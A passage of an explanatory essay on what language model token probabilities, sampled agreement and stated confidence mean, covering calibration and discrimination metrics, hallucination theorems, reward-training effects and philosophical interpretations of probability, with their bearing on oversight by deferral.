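# What language model output probabilities mean and whether oversight can rely on them

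## How a language model produces probabilities, and how confidence is measured

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use large language models to build their answers one piece at a time from these probabilities. Researchers and companies would like to use the probabilities as a measure of confidence, so that they can act on an answer when the number is high and pass the case to a person when it is low. It is unclear whether this works, because the probability that a word comes next is not obviously the probability that a statement is true, and different ways of getting a confidence score from a model may disagree.

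Suppose someone asks a model who directed *Fight Club*, and it correctly answers "David Fincher". An engineer with access to the model's probabilities can look up the probability it assigned to each word when producing it, such as 0.92 for "David" and then 0.98 for "Fincher". These are token probabilities. An engineer without that access can ask the model the same question 100 times and count the answers that name Fincher. If 95 do, the sampled agreement is 95%. The user can also ask the model how confident it is. If it writes "75%", that is its stated confidence. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) uses the same film to explain how researchers measure confidence, and the 95% and 75% figures come from that paper. All the figures here are illustrative.

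### From text to token probabilities

Models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English a token is usually close to a word, while other languages are split more finely. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title by Einstein. The model uses the tokens so far, called the context, to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "So long and thanks for", the textbook's example model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that".

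Those probabilities come out of the last step of the computation. The network first produces a raw score for each token, its logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function named softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax exponentiates each logit, which makes it positive, then divides by the total over all tokens so that the results add up to 1. Only the gaps between logits matter, since adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. If all but two tokens have negligible probability and one of the two has a logit 0.85 above the other, softmax gives them about 0.70 and 0.30. Softmax produces a complete distribution over next tokens in every context, whether the question is about *Fight Club* or a film that does not exist.

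To produce more than one token, the software picks a token, adds it to the context and runs the model again. Given the question who wrote "The Origin of Species", a good model puts a high probability on "Charles", and once "Charles" is in the context, a high probability on "Darwin". The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

p(answer | question) = p(token 1 | question) × p(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

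For "David Fincher" that is 0.92 × 0.98, or about 0.90. Long answers have much lower probabilities. In Keeling and Street's example, 50 words with a probability of 0.8 each have a product of 0.000014. Numbers this small can round to zero in a computer, so software stores the logarithm of each word's probability (its logprob) and adds the logarithms instead of multiplying the probabilities. For the 50 words, the sum is −11.16.

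The product also shrinks as an answer gets longer, however good the answer is. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a common correction, which is to take the nth root of the product for an answer of n tokens. This brings the 50-word example back to 0.8 and makes long and short answers comparable, but the result is no longer the model's probability of producing that answer.

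Confidence is harder to measure when a model can word the same answer in several ways. Asked for the capital of France, it may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is unclear how to get from the token probabilities of any one phrasing to a confidence in the meaning they share. If the *Fight Club* model gives another 0.05 to "It was David Fincher", the 0.90 for the bare name understates how strongly its probabilities favour Fincher. One way to avoid this problem is to put the whole claim into the prompt, "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?", and look up the probability of the token "True". Multiple-choice questions also avoid it, because the probabilities can be read from the answer letters. But a model's probability for "True" after a claim is a different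 quantity from its probability of producing the claim unprompted, and the two need not be equal.

The token probability of even a fixed answer depends on the text before it, so a reported probability is nearly impossible to interpret without its prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five small models with freely downloadable weights on four sets of questions, held each answer fixed, and changed only the text before it. The average length-corrected probability of the answers was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them, which asked for a guess together with a probability.

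### Sampling, temperature and training

The model outputs a probability distribution over tokens, and the software around it chooses one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling picks a token at random, according to the probabilities in the distribution. Sampling from the full distribution occasionally produces nonsense, because the vocabulary contains many unlikely tokens whose small probabilities add up. *Large Language Models*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides, gives the example "The city of Paris is accordion Tuesday gravel." Operators can therefore exclude unlikely tokens, for instance by sampling only from the k most probable ones.

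They can also set a temperature, a number T by which the software divides every logit before applying softmax. Changing T changes nothing inside the model. Dividing the logits by T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that the total is 1 again. For example, suppose two tokens have probabilities of 70% and 30% when T is 1. At T = 0.5, squaring the probabilities gives 0.49 and 0.09, which rescale to about 84% and 16%. At T = 2, taking their square roots gives 0.84 and 0.55, which rescale to about 60% and 40%. The ranking of the tokens never changes, and as T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

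A model's logits depend on its training. In pretraining, an algorithm runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts its weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The result is a base model. Instruction tuning continues this process on a collection of instructions with suitable responses. In reinforcement learning, the model generates whole answers, and the algorithm raises the probability of those that score well. The score reflects human preferences or a check against a known solution, as in mathematics. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) groups everything after pretraining as post-training. A post-trained model still uses a softmax to produce probabilities, but its training has rewarded different things, so those probabilities need not estimate the same thing as the base model's.

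### Sampled agreement and stated confidence

Sampled agreement addresses the wording problem by drawing many answers to one question and grouping those that mean the same thing. Nakkiran and colleagues draw the answers at temperature 1, have a second language model reduce each to a short standard form, and group the ones that match. The largest group is the prediction, and its share of the answers is the confidence. With enough answers, that share approaches the summed probability of every phrasing with the same meaning, which for *Fight Club* is 0.90 plus 0.05. Keeling and Street contrast a model that names Fincher 95 times out of 100 with one that names Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, for a confidence of about 40%.

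Agreement also depends on the sampling settings. Under greedy decoding, all 100 answers would normally be identical, so agreement would be 100% on every question. A model that splits 70/30 between two one-token answers at temperature 1 would show an agreement of about 84% at temperature 0.5. Small samples add noise. With ten draws from a 70/30 split, the standard error is about 14 percentage points, and with a hundred it is still nearly 5. Agreement measures only the consistency of the model's answers, and *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes in its survey of such methods that consistency does not guarantee correctness. A model that has picked up a wrong attribution from its training text can repeat it in all 100 answers.

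*ConfTuner* (2025), which presents a method for training models to state their confidence accurately, points out that a model's stated confidence is a sequence of tokens, such as "Confidence: 80%", rather than a number. Those tokens are sampled from softmax probabilities like any others, so "75" has a token probability of its own, and another run might produce "90". Nothing in this process makes the written figure match the probability of the answer it describes, so a model can assign 0.90 to "David Fincher" and write 75% next to it.

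Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense classify hedging, refusals and expressions of doubt separately, as behavioural signals. They also observe that users, and other software acting on a model's output, see only the generated text. For most people, therefore, the only available confidence score is the one the model writes, whether or not it is reliable.

### Calibration

Whichever score a researcher picks, checking it takes two inputs per question: the score, and a judgment of whether the answer was right. The most familiar check is calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with 100 predictions that each have a confidence of 0.8, of which about 80 should be correct. In symbols, for every value p between 0 and 1,

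P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p.

"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" studied image and document classifiers. On one image test, a small network designed in 1998 had an average confidence close to its accuracy, while a much deeper modern network was more accurate but far too confident. Temperature scaling, one of the remedies the paper tested, uses the T of the previous paragraphs for a different purpose. The engineer chooses the value of T that makes confidence best fit accuracy on a set of labelled examples.

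Exact calibration is impossible to verify from a finite number of answers, so researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, commonly ten of equal width, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers there. A plot of the second against the first is a reliability diagram. If the model is calibrated, the plot follows the diagonal. Where the plot sags under that line the model is overconfident, and where it rises over the line the model is underconfident. Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number, the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by how many answers each bin holds:

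ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N the number overall. Say a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 48 are right, and 40 answers at 60%, of which 26 are right. The accuracies are 80% and 65%, the gaps 10 and 5 points, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

The value depends on how the researcher draws the bins, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that papers rarely justify the choice. The choice of prompt may matter more. Kim and Kang measured the gap between the ECE of stated confidence and the ECE of token probabilities. Changing the method of estimating ECE moved this gap by at most 0.027, whereas changing the text before the answer moved it by 0.287 on average. Calibration also depends on the set of questions, so a model that is calibrated on film trivia may be badly calibrated on tax law.

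The Brier score avoids bins. For each answer, take the confidence, subtract 1 if the answer is right or 0 if it is wrong, and square the result; the score is the average over all answers, and lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting one's true estimate gives the best expected score. If an answer has a chance q of being right and the reported confidence is p, the expected score is

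q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest when p equals q. With q at 0.7, an honest 70% has an expected score of 0.21, a bluff of 100% scores 0.30, and a noncommittal 50% scores 0.25.

### Discrimination

A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence scores don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If model A answers ten questions, gets seven right, and assigns 70% to every answer, its calibration error on these questions is zero. But the scores can't help a person decide which answers to check, because any cut-off passes all ten or stops all ten. Suppose model B gives the same ten answers but assigns 60% to each of the seven right ones and 50% to each of the three wrong ones. Model B is poorly calibrated, since all its 60% answers are right and all its 50% answers are wrong, but a cut-off at 55% separates the right answers from the wrong ones.

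| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the seven right answers | 70% | 60% |
| Confidence on the three wrong answers | 70% | 50% |
| ECE (0 is best) | 0 | 0.43 |
| Brier score (0 is best) | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| AUROC (1 is best) | 0.5 | 1 |

Model B, unlike Model A, shows discrimination, which means that its scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. There are 21 ways to pair one of the seven right answers with one of the three wrong ones. Model A gives both answers the same score in every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. Model B gives the right answer a higher score in every pair, so its AUROC is 1. AUROC depends only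 on the order of the scores, so adding ten points to every confidence would not change it.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard AUROC as the less useful measure for deployment, because it doesn't measure whether confidence values match actual accuracy. In the example, however, AUROC is the more useful measure for deferral, the practice of passing doubtful cases to a person or a stronger model. Anyone with enough labelled cases can discover that B's answers at 60% confidence are nearly always right and adjust the number, but adjusting A's numbers won't separate its errors from its correct answers. Calibration matters when somebody has to weigh the chance of an error against its consequences, because that requires accurate probabilities as well as a correct ranking.

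Discrimination, like token probability, depends on the prompt as well as the model. In Kim and Kang's experiment, token scores for the same answers had an average AUROC of 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the original prompt. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, higher than the token scores after the bare question but lower than those after the original prompt.

### Probabilities of what?

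A score can do well on all these measures even if no one has settled what it is the probability of. Softmax guarantees only that the numbers are non-negative and add up to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out that lengths and masses, suitably rescaled, also obey the axioms of probability, yet nobody considers them probabilities. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what "probability" means.

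Under the frequency interpretation, the probability of an attribute is the share of cases in some reference class that have it, or the share that would have it if the series of cases went on forever. Under the propensity interpretation, a probability is the physical tendency of a set-up, such as a die and the way it is thrown, to produce a certain outcome. Under logical and evidential interpretations, it is the degree to which a body of evidence supports a hypothesis, regardless of what anyone believes. Under the subjective interpretation, it is a credence, the degree of confidence an agent has in a proposition, and most defenders require the agent to be rational.

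## Mathematical results: what each stage of training makes the probabilities estimate

The choice among these interpretations depends partly on what training pushes token probabilities towards. Under some strong assumptions, mathematics gives a fairly clear answer for the main training stages. Pretraining pushes token probabilities towards frequencies in text. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of whatever scores well, so an answer's probability can rise far above its chance of being right.

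### Pretraining and frequencies in text

Pretraining grades a model by its log loss. For each token of the training text, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to it, which is 0 for a probability of 100%, about 0.7 for 50% and about 4.6 for 1%. Suppose a context comes up many times, and token i follows it in a share qᵢ of those cases. If the model assigns pᵢ to that token, its average loss in this context is

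−Σ qᵢ log pᵢ = −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ + Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, which doesn't depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far p is from q. Because log x is never more than x − 1,

Σ qᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ) ≤ Σ qᵢ (pᵢ / qᵢ − 1) = Σ pᵢ − Σ qᵢ ≤ 0,

where the sums run over the tokens that do follow the context. The left-hand side is minus the divergence, so the divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when p equals q. The loss is therefore smallest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text. This makes log loss a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, adds that it is essentially the only strictly proper rule that depends solely on the probability of the token that occurred.

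Aboulalaâ argues that a high probability means a continuation is typical, not that it is correct. If "The capital of Australia is" continues with "Canberra" 70% of the time and "Sydney" 30% of the time in some body of text, a model that assigns those same probabilities has an average loss of 0.61. Raising "Canberra" to 90% increases the loss to 0.76, and raising it to 100% makes the loss infinite, because "Sydney" sometimes appears. The best possible model of this text therefore produces the wrong capital in three cases out of ten.

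The derivation assumes enough data to fix the frequencies, but most long contexts appear once or never, so the network has to extrapolate from similar ones. It is estimating frequencies in a much larger, imaginary body of text, of which the training set is a sample. The derivation also assumes that some setting of the network's weights produces exactly the right frequencies and that training finds it. Aboulalaâ points out that real networks generally cannot represent the true distribution, so even with unlimited data the best fit is only the closest distribution they can represent. Finally, the derivation assumes that the contexts in use come from the same source as the training text. Log loss weights contexts by how often they occur, so a model can fit an unusual question badly with almost no increase in its average loss.

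Log loss also penalizes a model only slightly for giving a little probability to falsehoods that nobody writes. If a model lowers the probability of every real text by 5% and gives that probability to invented texts, its average loss per text rises by only −log 0.95, or about 0.05. But if it assigns zero probability to a single text that does occur, its loss is infinite. Aboulalaâ connects this asymmetry with hallucination, the production of plausible falsehoods.

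Instruction tuning normally uses the same log loss on a different collection of text, so the target becomes the frequency of each response in that collection. This can change what a probability means. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a coin biased towards heads. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, a model that minimizes log loss on accurate reports of its tosses gives "heads" a probability of 60%. But someone asked to predict each toss should always say heads, so a model that minimizes log loss on such predictions gives "heads" a probability of 100%.

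### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning the reward r(y) depends on the single answer y that the model produced. The average reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on the best-scoring answer, however narrow the lead. In practice developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the earlier model, whose probabilities are p₀. The quantity to maximize is then

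J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log(p(y) / p₀(y))

The second sum is a KL divergence, and β is a number that sets how much it counts. To find the best p, define

p\*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the total that makes these probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(p\*(y) / p₀(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into J and cancelling the terms in p₀ leaves

J(p) = β log Z − β Σ p(y) log(p(y) / p\*(y))

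Only the second term depends on p. It is β times another KL divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero when p equals p\*, so p\* is the optimum. The new probability is proportional to the old one times exp(reward/β). *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the formula is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or correctness checks.

Suppose the old model assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to the two possible answers to a question. If it is calibrated, the first answer is right 60% of the time over many questions that the model cannot tell apart from this one. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average rewards are also 0.6 and 0.4. The old odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and training multiplies them by exp(0.2/β). This factor is about 7.4 when β is 0.1 and about 55 when β is 0.05.

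| | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Probability before reward training | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Probability after, β = 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Probability after, β = 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The model has learned nothing new about these questions, and its first answer is still right 60% of the time. Reading 0.92 as the chance of being right therefore overstates accuracy by 32 points. Agreement among samples overstates it by about as much, since about 92 of 100 samples at temperature 1 will now give the first answer.

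Discrimination can survive this. In the example, if an answer's old probability and its chance of being right are both q, the logarithm of its new odds is log(q/(1−q)) + (2q−1)/β, which always increases with q. An answer with a 70% chance ends up at 0.992, still above the 0.92 of an answer with a 60% chance. Labelled cases would therefore still allow a correction, although the differences near 1 become very small. The order is preserved only because the reward tracks correctness. If human raters prefer the second answer, and the rewards are 0.4 and 0.6 instead, then at β = 0.1 the first answer falls from 0.60 to 0.17 and the ranking of the two answers reverses.

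*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, in which the old model is the prior and exp(r/β) is the evidence. This interpretation doesn't by itself make the result a reasonable degree of belief, because the strength of the evidence depends on β, which an engineer chooses. Halving β raised the first answer's probability from 0.92 to 0.99 without any new information about the question.

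The formula also describes an endpoint that a training run may never reach. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often make little difference in practice compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. A model's final probabilities may therefore depend as much on when its developer stopped training as on β.

### Why calibrated base models hallucinate

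If pretraining succeeds, the base model's probabilities match the frequencies in text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that such a model still produces falsehoods at a certain minimum rate, even if its training text contains none.

Their setting is deliberately simple. Each training document is drawn independently from a fixed source and contains at most one fact, which is always true. The facts are arbitrary, like what a certain person had for lunch last Tuesday, so they can't be predicted from a rule. False statements of the same kind vastly outnumber true ones, and the training data don't indicate which unseen statements are true. The model generates text without a prompt. It is calibrated if the statements it generates with probability z have an average frequency of z in the source.

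The argument starts from the share of the source's statements that the training set missed. A classical estimate of that share, which goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, is the fraction of training statements that appear exactly once. If half the lunches in the training set appear only once, then about half of any new posts will describe a lunch that the training set lacks. A calibrated model has to generate unseen statements at least about that often. But it can't tell the true ones from the false ones, and nearly all of them are false. With a probability of at least 99% over training sets of n documents,

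hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The last two terms are small for large training sets and for facts of this kind. Kalai and Vempala also describe a calibrated (though useless) algorithm that hallucinates at about this rate, so the bound is close to the best possible. The theorem doesn't cover everything people call hallucination. Arithmetic follows rules, and most book titles appear in many places, so the theorem doesn't imply that a model will get either wrong. Kalai and Vempala suggest that invented references may have other causes, such as limited model capacity.

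Calibration here compares the model's output with text, while the calibration used to judge confidence scores compares confidence with accuracy. A base model can be well calibrated in both senses and still hallucinate. If asked for a birthday that isn't in its training text, it might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Its answer would be wrong 364 times out of 365, but the probability it assigned to each date, about 0.3%, would match the chance of that date being right. Low token probabilities and disagreement among sampled answers would both show that it was guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and received three different wrong dates.

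That paper extends the theorem to models with prompts, to training text that includes "I don't know", and to errors of any kind. The idea is to turn the model into a classifier, which calls a statement valid if the model's probability for it exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The classifier's test set is half genuine text and half errors picked at random. Then

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ,

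where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ is the difference between the probability that the model and the source put on statements above the threshold.

The proof starts from the fact that twice the misclassification rate equals the share of errors above the threshold plus the share of genuine text below it. The model gives each error above the threshold a probability of more than 1/|E|, so the first share is at most their total probability. The second share is at most δ more than the probability the model puts below the threshold. Valid statements contribute at most |V|/|E| to that probability, and errors contribute the rest. Adding the two bounds gives the theorem.

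A model makes errors where valid statements are hard to recognize. Spelling is easy to learn, so models make few spelling errors. Arbitrary facts have no pattern to learn. For those missing from the training text, the misclassification rate can approach 1/2, which raises the lower bound on the model's error rate towards 100%. Errors can also come from a poor model. For example, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

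Kalai and colleagues recover the earlier result for arbitrary facts. As they explain it, if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. The full theorem is weaker for small data sets because it subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N from that share for N training examples, as well as δ and a small term for the number of wrong dates. Even if δ is zero, a 20% share guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% with a million examples and about 18% with a hundred million.

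The result then depends on δ. If a model puts too much total probability on the statements above the threshold, scaling all their probabilities down would reduce its log loss. Training that has reached a local minimum should therefore leave δ near zero, as long as the network is flexible enough to make that adjustment (Nakkiran and colleagues use a related argument for the calibration of whole answers). But a finished product can have a large δ. A program that always answers "I don't know" never errs, and its δ is close to 1 if the phrase is rare in the source. Kalai and colleagues therefore describe hallucination as inevitable only for base models. A database of questions and answers that replies "I don't know" to everything else would avoid it.

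Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that under Kalai and Vempala's main assumptions, any model that produces statements outside its training data hallucinates with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. Giving up calibration helps only if the model also stops producing new statements. This fits an experiment in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), which reduced hallucination by shifting probability onto well-learned facts. Das and Srivastava also stress that the framework defines a "fact" as anything the source can produce, with no separate test of truth. For a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia, a true statement that is absent from Wikipedia therefore counts as a hallucination.

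Other researchers have used computability theory to show that every language model hallucinates on infinitely many inputs. Those inputs can still be very rare, and for oversight the rate of errors matters far more than their existence. Suzuki, He and Tian (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, proved that the probability of hallucinating can become negligible with enough good training data.

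### Grading and guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore has an expected score of p, while abstaining scores 0. Any guess that could be right has a higher expected score than abstaining, even a guess at someone's birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way, and the tenth gave abstentions partial credit at most.

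The remedy is to subtract points for errors. If an error costs L and abstaining scores 0, answering has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L, which is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence t, set

L = t/(1 − t)

For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3.

| Confidence needed (t) | Penalty for an error | Expected score at a 60% chance of being right | Expected score at an 80% chance |
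|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

This rule depends on accurate confidence. The reward-trained model in the earlier example assigned 0.92 to an answer with a 60% chance of being right. A system that compared the 0.92 with a threshold of 0.75 would answer and lose 0.6 points per question on average.

Rewards can change how often a language model abstains, even though it only computes the next token and never chooses between answering and abstaining. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) concludes from this lack of choice that talk of incentives misdescribes the model, and that rewards can change its style but not the fact that it always generates something. But "I don't know" is also a string of tokens with a probability, so the KL formula applies to it like any other answer. Suppose a model gives "I don't know"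 a probability of 1%, and gives the other 99% to an answer with a 60% chance of being right. With β at 0.1, right-or-wrong grading reduces the probability of "I don't know" to about 1 in 40,000, while a penalty of 3 for wrong answers raises it to about 80%.

The reward alone can't make the model abstain on the right questions. If nothing in the network's computation differs between questions it gets right 60% of the time and questions it gets right 95% of the time, training will raise or lower the probability of "I don't know" equally on both. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the related point that Kalai and colleagues name both inability and incentive as causes of hallucination but do not separate them empirically.

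Another gap is that the guessing result concerns test scores, which do not themselves adjust a model's weights. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, replies that developers use such scores to select data, architectures and algorithms, so models end up optimized for them anyway. This is plausible, but it is a claim about how companies behave and not part of the theorem.

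The 2026 paper also tested the penalty rule on four leading models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 short factual questions. Each prompt stated the scoring rule, expressed as an equivalent reward for abstaining instead of a penalty for errors. The models abstained more as the required confidence rose, but telling them the threshold was not enough to make them apply it correctly. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than a program that always abstained.

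### Distance from the optimum

None of these theorems establishes how close a real model comes to the optimum. The log-loss result identifies the best possible probabilities but doesn't limit how far a given network can be from them on a given question. The KL result assumes that each answer's probability can be adjusted freely, but a network uses the same weights for every question, so training on one answer can shift the probabilities of others.

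The calibration terms in the hallucination theorems don't close this gap. An auditor can estimate δ by comparing training text with generated text. But δ concerns a single threshold, and it is zero for a model that gives every possible statement the same probability. Kalai and Vempala's measure covers all probability levels, but they concede that it may be intractable to compute because each fact can be worded in so many ways.

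Outsiders usually don't know a commercial model's reward, its β, or when its developer stopped training. If such a model assigns 0.92 to an answer, the mathematical results are consistent with a 92% chance that the answer is right, a 60% chance, or an even lower one if the reward favoured something other than correctness. Telling these cases apart requires grading the model's answers.

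## Conceptual analysis: token probabilities as frequencies, chances or evidential support

Grading measures how often answers with a token probability of 0.92 are right, but it doesn't determine what the 0.92 is a probability of. The objective interpretations are frequency, propensity and evidential support, none of which depends on what anyone believes. A coin toss is a convenient way to test all three because an experimenter can specify how the coin behaves.

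Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave small open models unfinished sentences such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails", rescaled to add up to 1. Every model gave heads the higher probability. When the prompt also included the coin's bias, "When I flip coins, they land on heads X% of the time", base models still gave heads roughly 60% to 80%, almost regardless of X. Instruction-tuned models did slightly better, mainly when X was close to 0 or 100. Suppose the prompt states a 60% chance of heads and a model assigns "heads" 0.7.

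### A frequency in text

Pretraining pushes token probabilities towards frequencies in text, so the 0.7 could be the share of texts in which "heads" follows these words. But nobody could have counted that share, because most long contexts occur once or never. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens, and Aboulalaâ explains that raw counts would give any new text a probability of zero.

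A network avoids this by compressing the context into a list of a few thousand numbers and scoring each candidate token by how well the token's own list matches it. Contexts with similar continuations get similar lists, so the training text that follows "the coin came up" also affects the probabilities after "it landed on". The 0.7 is a modelled frequency, comparable to an insurer's accident rate for a kind of driver it has never insured.

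It is also a frequency of words. To read it as a frequency of coin tosses, one would have to say which tosses.

### Reference classes and single cases

The toss in the prompt belongs to many classes. Heads come up in 60% of tosses of this coin, about half of tosses of all coins, and perhaps 70% of tosses that somebody wrote about. Choosing between such classes is the reference class problem. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the classical, logical, propensity and subjective interpretations have their own variants of the problem, so it isn't specific to the frequency interpretation. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise argues that calling the number a credence doesn't help, since one still has to know which facts should constrain it. In a language model, learned similarities between contexts, which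 nobody chose, determine in practice which class is used.

In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) asks what a probability for a single case could mean. In one example, a student named Karl is about to sit a statistics exam. We could measure his risk of failing by his failure rate in other exams or by other students' failure rate in statistics. Both measures are defensible, and they will usually differ. Adding more detail about Karl doesn't obviously lead to a true value, because the group of people who match him shrinks until only Karl is left. Even a coin toss might become predictable with enough detail about the thumb, the air and the table, and the probability of heads would then be 0 or 1.

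Dawid's alternative starts from forecasts, such as a daily chance of rain, and tests them against outcomes. The forecasts must be calibrated overall and in every subset of days that someone could pick out using only the forecaster's information. If it rains on every odd-numbered day and no others, a forecaster who always says 50% is right on average but fails on the odd-numbered days. Dawid shows that any two sets of forecasts that use the same information and pass all these tests must converge. The information therefore determines the probabilities in the long run, but never the value for a single case. Different information determines different probabilities, and in Dawid's view there are no objective individual risks behind them.

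Suppose a model gives a confidence score of 0.9 to each answer in a large set. Two thirds of the answers are about films, and 97% of those are right. The other third are about tax law, and 76% of those are right. Someone who sees only the score should put the chance that an answer is right at 90%, while someone who also sees that the question is about tax should put it at 76%. Both figures are valid relative to the information behind them. Dawid advises using the more detailed information when it is available, but warns that the more detail a forecast uses, the harder it is to make valid.

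*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that when a system makes many predictions at once, statistical methods can efficiently reduce the problem across all of them, even though they can't solve it for one individual. This usually applies to a rule for deferring uncertain answers, because the rule covers thousands of answers and some ambiguity about each is acceptable.

### The chance of an output

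The propensity interpretation seems unpromising at first, because the prompt describes a toss that has already happened. Arbital's *Correspondence visualizations for different interpretations of "probability"*, an online explainer, gives the example of a coin that someone has tossed and slapped onto their wrist. The coin is already heads or tails, so 0.7 can't be its current propensity.

The software that produces the answer does have a propensity, however. At temperature 1, with no tokens excluded, it samples the next token from the softmax probabilities, so 0.7 is exactly the chance that it will print "heads". This reading requires neither calibration nor assumptions about the training data. It would also hold for an untrained network with random weights, which suggests that it has little to do with coins.

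The reading is exact only for given sampling settings. A lower temperature would raise the chance of printing "heads", and greedy decoding would make it 100%. The draw normally comes from a pseudo-random number generator, so anyone who knew its starting value could work out the token in advance. On Dawid's account, the chance is still 0.7 relative to information that leaves out the starting value.

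Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flipping Against All Odds* that when a model reasons before answering, the probability of its final token depends on the reasoning it has just written. Suppose half of a model's reasoning texts end in "so I'll say heads" and the other half in "so I'll say tails". In either case, the next word will have a probability near 1, although the chance that the model answers "heads" to the original question is 50%. Estimating that chance requires running the whole process repeatedly, as sampled agreement does.

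Xiao and colleagues also measured how much a model's chance of producing an output can differ from the chance stated in the prompt. They asked Llama-3.1-70B to output 1 with a given probability and 0 otherwise, using 101 probabilities from 0 to 1 and 100 runs for each. When the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, the share of 1s differed from the target by 25 percentage points on average. When it gave both probabilities, the average difference was 12 points, although the two prompts describe the same distribution. The model could usually identify whether 100 flips generated by ordinary software came from a coin with a particular bias, so its poor sampling wasn't simply a failure to recognize the distribution.

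### Evidential support

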